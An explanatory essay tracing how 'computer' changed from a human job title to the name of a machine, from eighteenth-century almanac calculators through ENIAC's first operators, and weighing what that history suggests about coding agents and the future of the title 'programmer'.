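# How "computer" stopped being a job title, and what that suggests for "programmer"

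## The old job title and the argument built on it

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was ordinarily a person who did calculations for pay, usually following a plan that someone else had written. *When Computers Were People*, the opening chapter of a standard history of computing, quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of the job as "a person employed to make calculations in an observatory, in surveying, etc." Human computers calculated the tables that sailors, astronomers, surveyors and insurers relied on. Between about 1940 and the 1960s, machines took over that arithmetic, and "computer" came to mean the machine. Now that AI systems write a large share of new software, some programmers and commentators are using this history to ask whether the same will happen to "programmer".

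On 2 May 1892, the New York Times ran a notice headlined "A Computer Wanted". According to the transcription in *The first mention of “computer” in the New York Times* (2013), the civil service would hold an examination in Washington on 18 May to fill "the position of computer in the Nautical Almanac Office". Candidates would be tested in algebra, geometry, trigonometry and astronomy for two vacancies, one paying $1,000 a year and the other $1,400. The lower salary was worth about $24,650 in 2013 dollars.

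Congress set up the Nautical Almanac Office in 1849 so that American navigators and astronomers would no longer depend on foreign almanacs. Its staff calculated the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets by hand and checked each other's figures. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *History of the AA Department* repeats an old report that two computers working on the Moon's position at noon and midnight could finish and check one full set of calculations in a working day, so they could only just keep up with the Moon. A computer could also advance, as Simon Newcomb did. He became head of the office in 1877 and one of the most famous scientists in America.

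The vacancies in the 1892 notice were in the Nautical Almanac Office, though retellings tend to place them at the Naval Observatory. According to the Observatory, the office moved into the Observatory's new home only in 1893. Even in 1904, the Civil Service Commission examined for "computer, Nautical Almanac Office" and "computer, Naval Observatory" as separate posts, and for an "architectural computer" in a third office. The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Service Examinations*, which printed that list, adds that the Commission was having considerable difficulty finding qualified people.

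Other computers needed far less schooling. According to B. V. Bowden's 1953 book *Faster Than Thought*, a few mathematicians in revolutionary France decided how to calculate a new set of tables, half a dozen more people broke the operations into simple stages, and some eighty computers who knew only addition and subtraction did the rest. The same job title thus covered people who could handle the astronomy of the Moon and people who could only add and subtract. Anyone who argues that a machine took over the work of computers has to specify which computers they mean.

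### What programmers now make of it

The argument is that people were called "computers" because they did the computing, and the name passed to machines once machines could do it. "Programmer" has the same form, a verb with "-er" on the end, and coding agents (AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code with little step-by-step direction) now do much of the programming. So "programmer" may also come to mean a machine.

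The fullest version of the comparison is *Programmers Aren't People*, a June 2026 essay by Bonneville, a working programmer, but others made it earlier. In February, A Learning Day's short post *Human computers* (2026) called the idea of a person in the role of a computer "now quaint" and predicted the same for many tasks in knowledge work, "starting with software engineering". In April, the mathematician gkorpal wrote *Back to the future* just after watching *Hidden Figures*, the 2016 film about the Black women who calculated for the American space programme. He compared the threat that coding agents pose to programmers with the threat that IBM's mainframes posed to those women, and thought most of the women did best by learning to program.

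Others use the same history to argue that programmers will still be needed. In January 2026 the venture investor Marc Andreessen told the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky that "calculator" once meant a person too, one of a roomful doing arithmetic handed out by someone at the front. According to the transcript in *All Episodes*, he then went through machine code, punched cards, assembly language, C and the scripting languages to AI, which he called the next layer of "task redefinition under the job of programmer". He expects programmers to become ten, a hundred or a thousand times more productive, and says people will certainly go on overseeing the code. *The End of Programming as We Know It*, by the publisher Tim O'Reilly, tells nearly the same story of successive layers and rejects the prediction that developers will soon lose their jobs to AI.

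These writers agree on most of the facts. They disagree largely because "will programmers go the way of computers?" combines three questions, and each writer answers a different one or switches between them.

- Will the word move? This concerns usage: whether people who hear "programmer" some decades from now will think of a machine.
- Will machines do the work? This concerns the activities that programmers carry out today, and how many of them an AI system can complete without a person directing it.
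- What will happen to the people? This concerns how many of them have jobs, what the jobs pay, and whether those who lose one kind of work find another.

The post on A Learning a Day says that computers "completely replaced" human computers, then within a few sentences forecasts that a software engineer in 2028 will work very differently from one in 2018. The forecast is a much milder claim, because it assumes there will still be software engineers in 2028.

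### Terms for the work and for the machines

An *occupation* is a kind of paid work, a *job title* is its name, and a *task* is one of the activities it consists of. Calculating for an almanac was an occupation. The Almanac Office used the title "computer" for it in 1892. In 1888, The Harvard Crimson had passed on to students the office's notice of an examination in trigonometry, analytical geometry and calculus for the position of "assistant". It is not certain that the assistants did the same work as the later computers, but the exam subjects suggest it was similar. Finding the Moon's position at noon was one task in the occupation, and checking a colleague's figures was another.

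*Mechanisation* means giving a worker a machine that does part of a task while the worker still directs each step. With the Comptometer, a desk adding machine, the operator chose and keyed in each number, and the machine kept the running total. Mechanisation of this sort can create work as well as save it. Communications of the ACM's *The Last Solo Programmers* reports that Comptometer schools turned out more than 20,000 operators a year in the 1920s.

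*Automation* means having a machine carry out a whole task without a worker directing each step. ENIAC, the electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, ran through thousands of operations by itself once its staff had set it up for a problem. The punched-card machines that the astronomer Wallace Eckert brought to the Almanac Office in 1940 fall between mechanisation and automation. A tabulator could add up a whole deck of cards by itself, but somebody had to choose the deck and carry it to the next machine. Whether that counts as mechanisation or automation depends on how much of the work counts as one task. The same is true of software. An agent that writes a function on request automates the writing of that function, but a programmer who requests forty functions in a day still directs the writing of the program.

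*Role redefinition* is a change in the tasks that make up an occupation, whether or not its title changes. Around 1960, some of the human computers at the Langley laboratory in Virginia learned Fortran, an early programming language, and began writing instructions for a machine that did the sums they had once done themselves. This can be described as an old occupation with new tasks or as a group of women leaving one occupation for another, and both descriptions fit the facts. Similarly, people who argue over whether AI will "replace programmers" sometimes agree about what today's programmers will be doing all day and disagree only about whether to keep calling it programming.

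*Displacement*, finally, is people's loss of work to a machine that now does it. Automation doesn't necessarily cause displacement. A machine can take over most of an occupation's former tasks while the number of people in it grows, if a task becomes cheap enough that customers want much more of it or if the workers take on other tasks.

### How the answers come apart

Something like that has already happened in American software. According to the economist Brad DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, the United States had about 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025, it had 250,000 people under that title and 2.25 million under the title of software developer. Counting only "programmers" would suggest that the occupation had halved, when the two groups together had grown fivefold.

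The tasks had changed as well. DeLong's programmer of 1995 translated a fairly well-specified business need into code and had little to do with the program once it was running. His developer of 2025 spends much of the day choosing and combining ready-made components, and is also responsible for the running system, including when it fails at night. So fewer people held the old title, the work changed a good deal, and the total headcount rose. Since the figures end in 2025, just as coding agents were coming into wide use, they don't show how agents will affect employment. But they do show that it is unsafe to infer from a job title's decline what will happen to the people doing the work.

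Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, also gives different answers about the title, the work and the people. *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) reports his prediction that the title "software engineer" will start to go away by the end of 2026 and that "builder" will replace it. He also said that he had not edited a line of code by hand since the previous November, although he still checked what Claude produced. Platformer, a technology newsletter, later quoted him as saying that coding is effectively "solved" for the kind of work he does. He is more hopeful about the people than this suggests. He expects the change to be painful for many, but OODA Loop's *Claude Code's Creator on the End of the Software Engineer* notes that in the same interview he explained why AI may create more jobs than it destroys. His employer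 sells the tool, which is a reason to discount his confidence on all three questions, but his answers are consistent with each other.

A job's name can also pass to a device before the work does. In 1852 a New York publisher was selling Fuller's "Telegraphic computer", a calculating disc mounted on heavy cardboard. Crouch Rare Books' *Fuller's computing telegraph* describes this as a very early use of "computer" for an instrument. It was only one seller's advertising, forty years before the Almanac Office looked for its two computers, and people still did nearly all the calculating.

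A machine might also take over the work without inheriting the name. In *Computers will again become People*, the software developer ivoras imagines AI systems that stop writing programs and do whatever the user asks "by hand", as the clerks of the 1940s did. The AI would then be a computer in the old sense, and nobody, human or machine, would be a programmer, because there would be no programs to write. ivoras thinks this may be a bad idea, since human computers at least compared their results with one another. The simple argument from the word "computer" leaves out the possibility that the job could disappear this way.

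### Dates

The earliest use of "computer" that the Oxford English Dictionary records, from 1613, praises a man who was good at arithmetic and does not refer to a job. PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society* summarises a talk in which the historian David Alan Grier traced organised groups of human computers to the return of Halley's comet in 1758. U.S. Naval Observatory's *History of The Nautical Almanac* dates the first volume of Britain's Nautical Almanac, which held data for 1767, to 1766. Some accounts date ENIAC to 1945 and others to 1946, because it began work at the end of 1945 and the Army showed it to the public early in 1946.

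The idea of doing without programmers is also older than coding agents. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026) collects earlier promises, and its 1981 entries include The Last One, a commercial British program that generated code from menu choices.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1613 | Earliest recorded use of "computer", for a person |
| 1758 | Halley's comet returns; first organised groups of human computers |
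| 1766 | Britain publishes the first Nautical Almanac |
| 1790s | Gaspard de Prony organises some eighty computers in France to make new tables |
| 1812 | Charles Babbage, by Bowden's account, has the idea of calculating tables by machinery |
| 1849 | Congress establishes the US Nautical Almanac Office |
| 1852 | Fuller's "Telegraphic computer" on sale in New York |
| 1880s | Harvard's observatory hires women as computers |
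| 1892 | The New York Times prints "A Computer Wanted" |
| 1920s | Comptometer schools train more than 20,000 operators a year |
| 1940 | Punched-card machines come into use at the US Nautical Almanac Office |
| 1945–46 | ENIAC begins work and the Army shows it to the public |
| 1957 | IBM releases Fortran |
| About 1960 | Human computers at Langley learn Fortran |
| Mid-1960s | "Computer" now ordinarily means a machine |
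| 1981 | James Martin publishes *Application Development Without Programmers*; The Last One goes on sale |
| 1995 | About 500,000 computer programmers in the United States |
| 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code in February; the United States has about 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers |
| 2026 | Cherny predicts in February that the title "software engineer" will start to go away; Bonneville's essay appears in June |

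## How human computers worked and how machines took over the arithmetic

In a large hand calculation, somebody chose the mathematical method, somebody turned it into a written plan, computers did the arithmetic, and somebody checked the results. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut divided the work this way when he and his colleagues predicted the return of Halley's comet. His critic Jean d'Alembert thought the result more "laborious than deep", but according to The New Atlantis, Grier considers this division of labour Clairaut's most important innovation. Later computing rooms divided the work very differently from one another, which largely determined whose work a machine could do.

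### De Prony's tables and the method of differences

Gaspard de Prony, who organised the French tables of the 1790s, kept the four kinds of work strictly apart. He had to produce some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. The historian Lorraine Daston, in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, traces his scheme to Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker does one small step. De Prony decided to "manufacture" his logarithms "as one manufactures pins".

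The planners, or "algebraicists", turned the mathematicians' formulas into long series of additions and subtractions, and the computers did about a thousand of these a day. The computers worked in duplicate so that a disagreement between two sheets would reveal a mistake. According to PSW Science, most of the computers had been personal servants to aristocrats, and the job took nearly six years.

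Addition and subtraction were enough because de Prony used the method of differences. Suppose a table must list n² + n + 41 for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting each value from the next gives the first differences, and doing the same with the first differences gives the second differences.

| n | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
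| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The second difference is always 2. The step from n to n + 1 adds (n + 1)² + (n + 1) + 41 − (n² + n + 41) = 2n + 2, which grows by 2 each time n grows by 1.

A planner who knows this can give a computer two instructions: add 2 to the last first difference, then add the result to the last value. For n = 5, the steps are 8 + 2 = 10 and 61 + 10 = 71. The computer doesn't have to square anything or know the formula.

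The differences also make mistakes visible. If somebody works out each value separately from the formula and writes 54 instead of 53 for n = 3, the second differences are 2, 3, 0, 3 where they should all be 2, and the first wrong one is on the row with the wrong entry. A mistake in adding is harder to spot, because each value builds on the one before it. If the computer adds 6 to 47 and gets 54, every later value will be 1 too high, but the second differences will be wrong for only two rows. So a careful planner also calculates a distant value in advance. For n = 10 the formula gives 151, so a computer who gets 152 has made a mistake.

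Logarithms are harder to tabulate by differences because none of their columns of differences is exactly constant. Over a short stretch of the table, however, one of the later columns changes so little that a planner can treat it as constant, then start again from freshly calculated values before the error reaches the last decimal place. Choosing a safe length for each stretch took mathematical training that the people doing the adding did not have.

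De Prony remarked that the sheets with the fewest mistakes came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence". Charles Babbage, who planned his calculating engines a generation later, often repeated the remark. He reasoned that if people could add so reliably without thinking, a machine could too. But nobody published de Prony's tables in full, few people used them, and Babbage never finished his engines. For most of the nineteenth century, people did their calculations in other ways.

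### Computing at home and at Greenwich

The computers of the British Nautical Almanac did much more than add. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, could not find enough staff for the almanac at the Greenwich observatory, so he paid people around the country to calculate at home. He sent them step-by-step instructions, which he called "precepts", and printed forms that showed which value to look up in which of fourteen books of tables. Each computer calculated a whole month of the Moon's positions or of tide predictions. A second person, the "anti-computer", calculated the same month, and a "comparer" checked the two sets of results against each other.

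In 1831 the almanac moved its calculating to an office in London. William Dunkin, a former miner who had computed from his home in Cornwall, was the only one of its home computers to move with it. He regretted the loss of his independence for the rest of his life. The other home computers lost this work decades before the almanac used any calculating machines.

Dunkin's son Edwin started as a computer at Greenwich in August 1838, aged seventeen, under the Astronomer Royal George Airy. He sat down at eight in the morning in front of a large book of printed forms for calculating the position of Mercury. The principal computer gave him a little instruction, he studied the examples in the tables, and he worked until eight in the evening. Airy cut the working day from eleven hours to eight that year.

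Daston disputes the frequent description of Airy's room as a factory for calculation, because his computers took turns observing at night, moved between tasks and could win promotion. One of them, Edwin Dunkin, eventually became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. The American Nautical Almanac Office was looser still. Simon Newcomb recalled that the staff could work more or less where and when they liked as long as they finished on time. One of them, the philosopher Chauncey Wright, did a year's calculations in two or three months by staying up late and smoking cigars.

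Human computers did as little multiplication as they could. David Gibbs described the desks in the University of Edinburgh's mathematical laboratory in a 1915 manual, quoted in *My Early Experiences with Scientific Computation*. Every desk had one book that listed squares, cubes and square roots, and another that gave the product of any two numbers below 1,000. With these, a computer could multiply by finding the right page. Since the arithmetic had already been done, the computer's skill lay in looking things up, keeping the columns straight and noticing when a number looked wrong.

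### The Mathematical Tables Project and the firing tables

De Prony's way of working returned in New York in 1938. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), the American agency that gave public jobs to the unemployed during the Depression, set up the Mathematical Tables Project to produce tables of functions such as logarithms and exponentials. NIST, the US standards agency, counts the project as part of its own history and says the project had a staff of 450 by 1940 and was the largest computing organisation in the world. Its first professional mathematician was Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate but could not find a job in mathematics.

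According to an interview in Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005), some of the workers did not understand negative numbers and most could not do division. The planners therefore set up separate groups for adding, subtracting and multiplying, and a tiny one for long division. A plan for such a room had to spell out what a trained assistant would already know, such as which of two numbers to subtract from the other.

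This was unusual for its time. Grier (1998) points out in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* that most earlier groups had employed well-educated assistants who could work independently. He credits the project with 28 published volumes of tables, while NIST counts 37.

The Army's computers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland had much harder work. They made firing tables, which listed the angle at which to fire a gun to reach a given distance. Each combination of gun and ammunition needed its own table. Light (1999), in *When Computers Were Women*, estimates that the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory recruited about two hundred women for this work during the Second World War. One of them, Kathleen McNulty, who had just graduated in mathematics, later described the procedure.

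The computer began with the shell's speed as it left the gun, the angle of the barrel, and a number for how well that type of shell cut through the air. Each line of the calculation covered a short interval, typically a tenth of a second. She worked out how much gravity and the air would change the shell's speed and direction in that interval, then where the shell would be at the end of it, and started the next line from there. By McNulty's account, the equation involved about fifteen multiplications and a square root. When the shell slowed to the speed of sound it began to wobble, so she might switch to intervals of a hundredth of a second. Every four lines she checked her figures with Simpson's rule, a formula for adding up a changing quantity from its values at regular intervals. At the end she calculated the highest point of the flight and where the shell would land, which usually fell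 between two lines.

Calculating a one-minute flight at intervals of a tenth of a second would have taken a computer 600 lines and some 9,000 multiplications. The usual estimate for such a flight with a desk calculator is 20 hours, which would leave eight seconds to do each multiplication and write it down. The computers therefore probably used longer intervals wherever the shell flew smoothly, and choosing the interval took judgement.

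The Army also sent members of the Women's Army Corps to the University of Pennsylvania to train as computers. They had forty hours of classes a week, which ran from elementary algebra to simple differential equations and included the use of calculating machines. Despite this training, the laboratory graded its computers as "subprofessional".

### Turing's rule-follower and the 1942 memo

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out much of the theory of computing machines, explained the new machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) by comparing them with human computers. He imagined a human computer who follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The rules are in a book, which changes with each new job. The computer has unlimited paper and may use a desk calculator, though Turing thought the calculator unimportant.

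He then described a digital computer as having three parts. The store corresponds to the human computer's paper, including the pages on which the rules appear. The executive unit carries out individual operations, such as a multiplication. The control makes sure that the machine follows the instructions correctly and in the right order. A human computer does the work of both the executive unit and the control.

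Turing defined the human computer's job for the purposes of his argument, and he knew that his description simplified it. He called the rule book a "convenient fiction", because human computers actually remember what they have to do. Anyone who wants a machine to copy them, he wrote, has to ask them how they do it and turn the answer into a table of instructions. He noted that writing such tables was usually called "programming".

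De Prony's adders come close to Turing's rule-follower, but other computers were far from it. In the 1920s, the superintendent of the British Nautical Almanac could tell W. F. Doaken to "Do the Moon Transit", and Doaken would plan the work himself and deliver pages ready for the printer four or five months later.

A memo of 27 April 1942 about the computing staff at the Langley laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, shows what employers thought they gained by employing human computers. Smithsonian magazine's *“Hidden Figures” and Human Computers* (2018) names its author as R. H. Cramer, who represented the Curtiss aircraft company at Langley, though historians sometimes quote the memo as NACA policy. Cramer was telling Curtiss's personnel manager how the company might set up something similar, so the memo records what an impressed visitor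 learned from the engineers.

Engineers at Langley tested a model of a wing or propeller in a wind tunnel, changed one feature slightly and tested it again. Each test produced a large amount of data, and at first the engineers did the calculations themselves, which delayed the research. Cramer argued that "freeing the engineers from calculating detail" brought in more than the computers' salaries cost. The engineers admitted that the women employed as computers were faster and more accurate than they were. Cramer attributed the difference largely to the engineers' feeling that repetitive calculation wasted their education.

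McLennan and Gainer's (2012) history of the Langley computers gives salaries we can use to check his reasoning. A junior computer started at $1,440 a year and a junior engineer at $2,600. According to the 1942 account, the computers also did more in a morning than an engineer working alone could finish in a day. If that was true, calculations cost Langley less than a third as much when computers did them as when engineers did. The saving depended on low pay as well as speed, since most of the computers had degrees and men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers.

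The computers at Langley mainly read photographs of manometers, ran calculations on worksheets and plotted the results as graphs. Manometers are liquid-filled tubes whose levels show the air pressure at points on the model. Somebody checked everything before it went back to the engineers, who used it to design the next test. Paul Ceruzzi, the curator who studied the memo, concluded that the job needed skill and judgement, because the women had to organize the calculations themselves and sometimes smooth the data or fill gaps in it. Turing's rule-follower could do these things only with exact written instructions.

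### What each machine took over

Five kinds of machine entered computing rooms between the 1870s and the 1940s. The times in the table are for calculating the path of one shell that flies for about 60 seconds.

| Machine | Work it took over | Work it left to people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk calculator | Single additions, multiplications and divisions | Planning, entering numbers, writing down every result, checking | 12 to 20 hours |
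| Punched-card machines | Sorting, and adding up long columns | Planning, punching the cards, moving them between machines | Not known |
| Differential analyser | All the arithmetic of a trajectory | Setting up the shafts and gears, watching the run, reading the results | 15 minutes |
| Relay calculator | A sequence of operations on each card, and some checking | Planning, wiring the plug-boards, handling the cards | Not known |
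| ENIAC | All the arithmetic, and the repetition of steps | Planning, setting switches and cables, finding faults | 30 seconds |

The first calculating machine to sell in significant numbers was the Arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar invented in 1820. Only about 500 had sold by 1865, but some 18,000 were in use by 1910. By 1920 there were desk machines that multiplied and divided automatically. Kempf (1961) explains in *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* that they still needed an operator's constant attention, because somebody had to enter the numbers and write down each result before going on to the next step. Weik (1961) writes in *The ENIAC Story* that a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to compute a 60-second trajectory. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours. The methods varied, so both figures may be right.

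In the 1880s, Herman Hollerith devised a punched-card system for the American census. Clerks recorded each fact as a hole in a card, and machines sorted and counted the cards. In calculation, a number punched once could go through the machines many times, but someone still had to punch it. When the British Nautical Almanac considered using Hollerith machines for the Moon's positions, the plan required operators to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards. Georges Bolle, a French railway accountant and great enthusiast for the machines, thought an operator could punch at most 300 cards in a six-and-a-half-hour day, and could keep that up for only fourteen days in a row each month.

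Vannevar Bush and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished the first differential analyser in 1930. It represented quantities by the turning of shafts instead of by digits. Its main component was a small wheel resting on a spinning disc. The farther the wheel sat from the centre, the faster it turned, so if its distance from the centre stood for a shell's speed, its total turning gave the distance the shell had travelled. With enough of these units connected, the machine could trace a whole trajectory in one run, and a pen drew the result.

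Aberdeen's analyser had ten such units and the University of Pennsylvania's had fourteen. At Aberdeen, the mechanical amplifiers that drove the shafts often failed towards the end of a long run, so the operators lost the whole calculation. Engineers at Pennsylvania replaced them with electronic ones. Changing to a different problem meant taking apart the connections between the shafts and making new ones.

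The IBM relay calculators, which reached Aberdeen in the autumn of 1944, went back to digits and cards. *Programming Principles for the IBM Relay Calculators* (Lynch and Johnson, 1949) was the manual for staff learning to use them. Each machine read a card every 0.6 seconds and could multiply two six-digit numbers in about a third of that time. Staff gave it orders by plugging wires into a pair of boards. To move a number between registers, for example, an operator plugged in one wire that made the first register send and another that made the second receive at the same point in the cycle. The machine could also compare two sets of results and stop if they differed, which had been the job of the Nautical Almanac's comparer. If a problem was too long for one run, the machine punched its intermediate results onto cards, and an operator fed them in again.

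ENIAC was electronic and far faster. It multiplied two ten-digit numbers in 2.6 thousandths of a second, and Weik reports that it computed the trajectory of a shell's 60-second flight in 30 seconds. Its planners did much the same work as de Prony's algebraicists. According to Kempf's monograph for U.S. Army Ordnance, they broke a problem into basic sequences, then each sequence into single operations. But their plan took the form of switch settings and cable connections. A part called the master programmer repeated the sequences and could change their order based on earlier results.

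According to Weik, setting up and checking a new problem on ENIAC took weeks. If it took two weeks of day-and-night work, a differential analyser already set up for trajectories could have calculated more than 1,300 of them in that time. ENIAC was therefore worth setting up only for jobs that were very large or came up repeatedly. Firing tables were ideal because the same set-up served for one trajectory after another with new starting values. In 1948 the laboratory rebuilt the machine so that the cables could stay in place for most trajectory problems, which saved considerable time.

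By Weik's figures, a differential analyser calculated a trajectory 80 times faster than a person with a desk calculator, and ENIAC was 30 times faster than the analyser. The analyser could therefore have eliminated most of the hand arithmetic in a trajectory before electronic computers existed, but the Army kept hiring human computers until the war ended.

### Whether machines increased the demand for human computers

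Daston argues that reliable calculating machines did not get rid of human computers and "may have actually increased the number of humans involved". Her main evidence comes from the British Nautical Almanac, where Leslie Comrie began introducing machines in the late 1920s.

When Comrie proposed leasing a Hollerith machine to calculate the Moon's positions, he estimated the cost at £607, made up of about £264 for rental, £100 for cards, £234 for extra operators and £9 for extra electricity. The old methods cost £500 a year. He told the Admiralty that later gains in speed and accuracy would justify the heavy initial cost. By the early 1930s, the office had also hired half a dozen unmarried women to operate its new calculating machines, and it was still running a year behind schedule.

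Comrie reported that preparing the work for the machines and their operators now took up 20 or 30 per cent of the whole calculation. The Moon transit, once done by one man, now took six or seven people and 100 to 120 different sets of instructions. Two of the new staff each needed three months of private teaching from Comrie before they could do their part. The new methods were still at least 20 per cent cheaper than the old ones.

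This is good evidence that the machines added staff inside the office at first, but much weaker evidence that they increased the total number of people calculating. Comrie was also taking work away from people outside the office, including retired staff, their relatives, clergymen and teachers, who had calculated at home for extra income. Daston does not count them, so the total may have gone up or down. The almanac clearly replaced well-paid people who worked on their own with poorly paid people who worked under supervision. Daston also shows that the work remained tiring. A 1931 psychological study found that operators of one calculating machine had to perform sixteen steps for each calculation and could not keep up the necessary concentration without rest.

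Grier's history suggests other reasons why the number of human computers rose. The Mathematical Tables Project became the largest computing group of its day because the WPA wanted to give people jobs, not because machines had created the demand. Many of the project's workers had only pencil and paper. According to MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, WPA projects had such a reputation for failure that the agency at first could not find a mathematician willing to lead this one.

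The war also increased the demand for human computers, even at Aberdeen, where the laboratory had machines to help. In 1939 the laboratory had a handful of skilled civilian computers, desk calculators and one differential analyser. It hired more people early in 1942, but work still piled up. That June the Army contracted for the exclusive use of Pennsylvania's analyser, and both analysers then ran day and night. Each run saved many hours of hand calculation, but the staff still grew to about two hundred women because the Army wanted far more trajectories than the machines and the existing staff could produce together.

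These are the staff numbers for the main computing groups at individual organisations, so they do not measure the size of the whole occupation.

| Decade | Organisation | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1790s | De Prony's tables | 70 to 80 computers, with seven or eight planners |
| 1930s | British Nautical Almanac | About six women operating the new machines |
| 1930s | Langley | Five computers in 1935 |
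| 1940s | Mathematical Tables Project | 450 people in 1940 |
| 1940s | Langley | 75 computers in 1942; about 400 women trained by 1946 |
| 1940s | Aberdeen | About 200 women during the war |
| 1960s | Aberdeen | 122 people in the Computing Laboratory in 1961 |

The figure of 400 for Langley counts everyone the computing department had trained since 1935, so fewer than that worked there at any one time. Langley as a whole also grew, from 940 employees in 1941 to 3,220 in 1945. Its computers used desk calculators throughout, but the number of computers rose mainly because the laboratory was testing more aircraft.

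Navy funding kept the Mathematical Tables Project running until the late 1940s. By then, NIST notes, human computers were beginning to lose their advantage over automatic ones. In 1961, Aberdeen's Computing Laboratory had several electronic machines, and Kempf lists its staff as 51 mathematicians, 15 electronics engineers, four operators of punched-card equipment, 38 maintenance and support workers, and 14 soldiers. No one is listed as a computer, though many of the mathematicians probably spent their days preparing work for the machines.

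## What became of the human computers

About two hundred women computed for the Army's laboratory at Aberdeen during the war, yet Kempf's list of its staff in 1961 includes no computers. For most of the women, the end of the war was probably a bigger reason the work ended than ENIAC and its successors. A few became the first programmers of the new machines. At Langley and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, women went on working as computers long after ENIAC.

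### Junior engineers' work under another title

The job had changed before any electronic machine arrived. In 1948 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor explained that employers had created the title "engineering computer" for women during the war, because until then young engineers had done such calculations as part of their training after college. Light, who quotes the explanation, sees employers redefining a job around the women they were hiring. The calculations were much the same, but junior engineers had done them for a while before moving on to design, whereas they were an engineering computer's whole job.

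Langley's pay scale left human computers little room to rise. A chief computer, the highest grade, earned $3,200 a year in the 1940s, according to *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012). That was only $600 more than a junior engineer earned in his first year.

Women still had good reasons to want the job. Rowena Becker earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina before she joined Langley in 1942, where even the lowest grade paid $1,440. Langley also let its computers stay on after they married and had children, which few employers did. In 1943 two nurses bought a house in nearby Hampton to run as a nursery, where the women could leave children for the day or board them for the week.

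Light describes ballistics computing as a man's job in the First World War that became a woman's job in the Second. The change was probably more gradual. Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?* notes that Forest Ray Moulton, the astronomer who ran the Army's ballistics office in Washington in the first war, hired both men and women, and that his chief computer was Elizabeth Webb Wilson. The historian Nathan Ensmenger writes in *Women Were First Computer Programmers* that by 1943 nearly all of Aberdeen's computers were women, and so were their immediate supervisors.

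### The six women who set up ENIAC

In the summer of 1945 Captain Herman Goldstine, the Army's liaison with the ENIAC project, assigned "six of the best computers" to learn to program the machine. They were Kathleen McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Ruth Lichterman, Elizabeth Snyder and Marlyn Wescoff. The engineers were building ENIAC in Philadelphia, where the Army had about 80 of its human computers, according to *The Age of Female Computers* (Schembri, 2017).

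The six got the new title of operator. Light classes the work as clerical, with slightly more pay and status than other clerical jobs. The laboratory had graded even Lila Todd as "subprofessional", and she was already a supervisor when McNulty started as a computer.

The women first went to Aberdeen to learn how to wire the control boards of punched-card machines. Then somebody handed them ENIAC's wiring diagrams and told them, as McNulty remembered it, to figure out how the machine worked and then how to program it. One of the engineers explained the accumulator, the unit that stored and added numbers. Once they understood that, they could trace most of the other circuits themselves.

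They had to do this largely from drawings. According to APS's *December 1945*, the six were not allowed to see the machine until November, when two physicists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory needed help loading a problem. The physicists had written out their calculation on huge sheets of paper, and the women turned it into settings on a machine that nobody had formally tested. The job used about a million punched cards. ENIAC could store so few numbers that the operators had to punch intermediate results onto cards and feed them back in. Nobody told the women that the calculation concerned a new thermonuclear bomb. The first run was on 10 December, and within a month the physicists had found several flaws in their design.

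Snyder and Jennings also wrote the trajectory program for ENIAC's public demonstration in February 1946. Schembri quotes Jennings's story that, the night before, the calculated shell kept going into the ground instead of stopping when it landed, and that Snyder came in the next morning knowing which switch to change. Goldstine credited himself and his wife Adele, a mathematician who wrote ENIAC's operating manual, with preparing the demonstration, with some help on the simpler problems from "Holberton and his girls". John Holberton supervised the operators.

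The New York Times reported that ENIAC had taken fifteen seconds to solve a problem that would have taken a trained man several weeks. Jennifer Light objects that this figure left out the time the women had spent setting up the problem. When the Army used a photograph of the machine in a recruitment advertisement that October, it cropped out the two women in the background.

Automation made the work harder and more interesting for these six women. They crawled inside the machine to find burnt-out vacuum tubes, and Jennings thought they could diagnose faults as well as the engineers because they understood both the machine and the problem it was solving. But Goldstine had picked them for their ability, and they were about 3 per cent of the women who had computed for the laboratory.

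### What happened to the rest of the Army's computers

ENIAC probably didn't cause the first job losses. The Army's instructions for letting staff go date from 29 January 1946, before the machine's public dedication, and it didn't move to Aberdeen until 1947. People were still getting work as human computers, but fewer of them were women. The Women's Bureau reported in 1948 that most wartime research projects had ended after Japan's surrender. In those that continued, existing staff and men leaving the forces took the few mathematical jobs. The bureau expected the trend to go on: "As women leave, men will be hired to replace them". At the National Bureau of Standards, Light notes, men back from the war had taken most of the vacant computing jobs by 1946.

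Most women with mathematics degrees went into teaching or took jobs with insurance companies and other businesses. The Army needed more calculations in later years, but by then it had machines to do them. ENIAC may have directly put few human computers out of work but removed the reason to hire new ones.

The six had better prospects, an advantage that went to the few who happened to be there first. Bilas, McNulty and Snyder moved to Aberdeen with ENIAC and stayed briefly, while Lichterman stayed for two years. Jennings went on to program BINAC and UNIVAC I, early machines from the company founded by ENIAC's designers, Mauchly and Eckert. Snyder, who married John Holberton, wrote the first program for sorting large files of data and helped develop COBOL, a programming language for business. The National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing* attributes the demand for their skills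 to the newness of the field, which left employers with no existing workforce to draw on.

### Langley

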